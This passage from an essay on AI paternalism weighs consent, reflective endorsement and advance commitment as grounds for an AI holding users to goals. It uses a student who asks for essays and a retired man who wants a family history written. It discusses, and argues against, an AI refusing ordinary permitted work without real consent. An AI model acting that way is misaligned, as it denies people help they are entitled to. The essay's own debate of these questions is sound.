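Consent is a better answer. Laukkonen and colleagues compare a good AI to a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement people seek out because it is better than their own, though they still make the final decision themselves. They distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from goals that somebody else defines or enforces, and they accept that some people will want a system that simply follows instructions. If the student chose a strict tutor in September, he has little ground for complaint when it is strict. But most people never change a setting, so most will get the default, and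 a sentence in the terms of service isn't real consent to an AI refusing to write one's essays. The first time the student requests an essay, the AI could ask whether he wants it written for him or wants to get better at writing essays, which would take him a few seconds to answer.

When people have never said what they want, designers can rely on what those people would endorse on reflection, as Anthropic does. But the AI has to predict what they would endorse, and a designer who thinks struggle ennobles people will build an AI that expects everyone to approve of struggle. Asking people afterwards doesn't fully solve this, because the way the AI treated them may shape their answer. The student may become a keen writer who is grateful that the AI refused to write his essays for a year, or a keen footballer who is grateful for the evenings he had free because it wrote them. He could endorse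 either outcome, so reflective endorsement gives designers no basis for choosing between them.

Advance commitment relies less on guesswork, since the AI holds the student to a rule he made himself. Laukkonen and colleagues want models that can resist a short-term preference when it conflicts with long-term goals the user has *stated*. But a student who made a rule in September may have good reason to drop it in December, when he has flu, three deadlines and a mother in hospital, none of which he knew about when he made it. A delay before he can cancel the rule helps to separate such reasons from a passing mood, but it has to fit the task. If his essay is due on Friday, a week's delay amounts to a refusal, while a delay until the next morning would give him time to reconsider and still get help.

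Parents and teachers already make such decisions for children, and a school can set up a tutor that gives only hints, as in OpenAI's example. This is still paternalism, but the child knows the people who make the decisions, they answer for the result, and it ends when the child grows up. It does not justify an AI treating the retired man the same way. If the AI has asked him whether he would like to write the family history himself, and he says he only wants his grandchildren to have it, the AI should write it.
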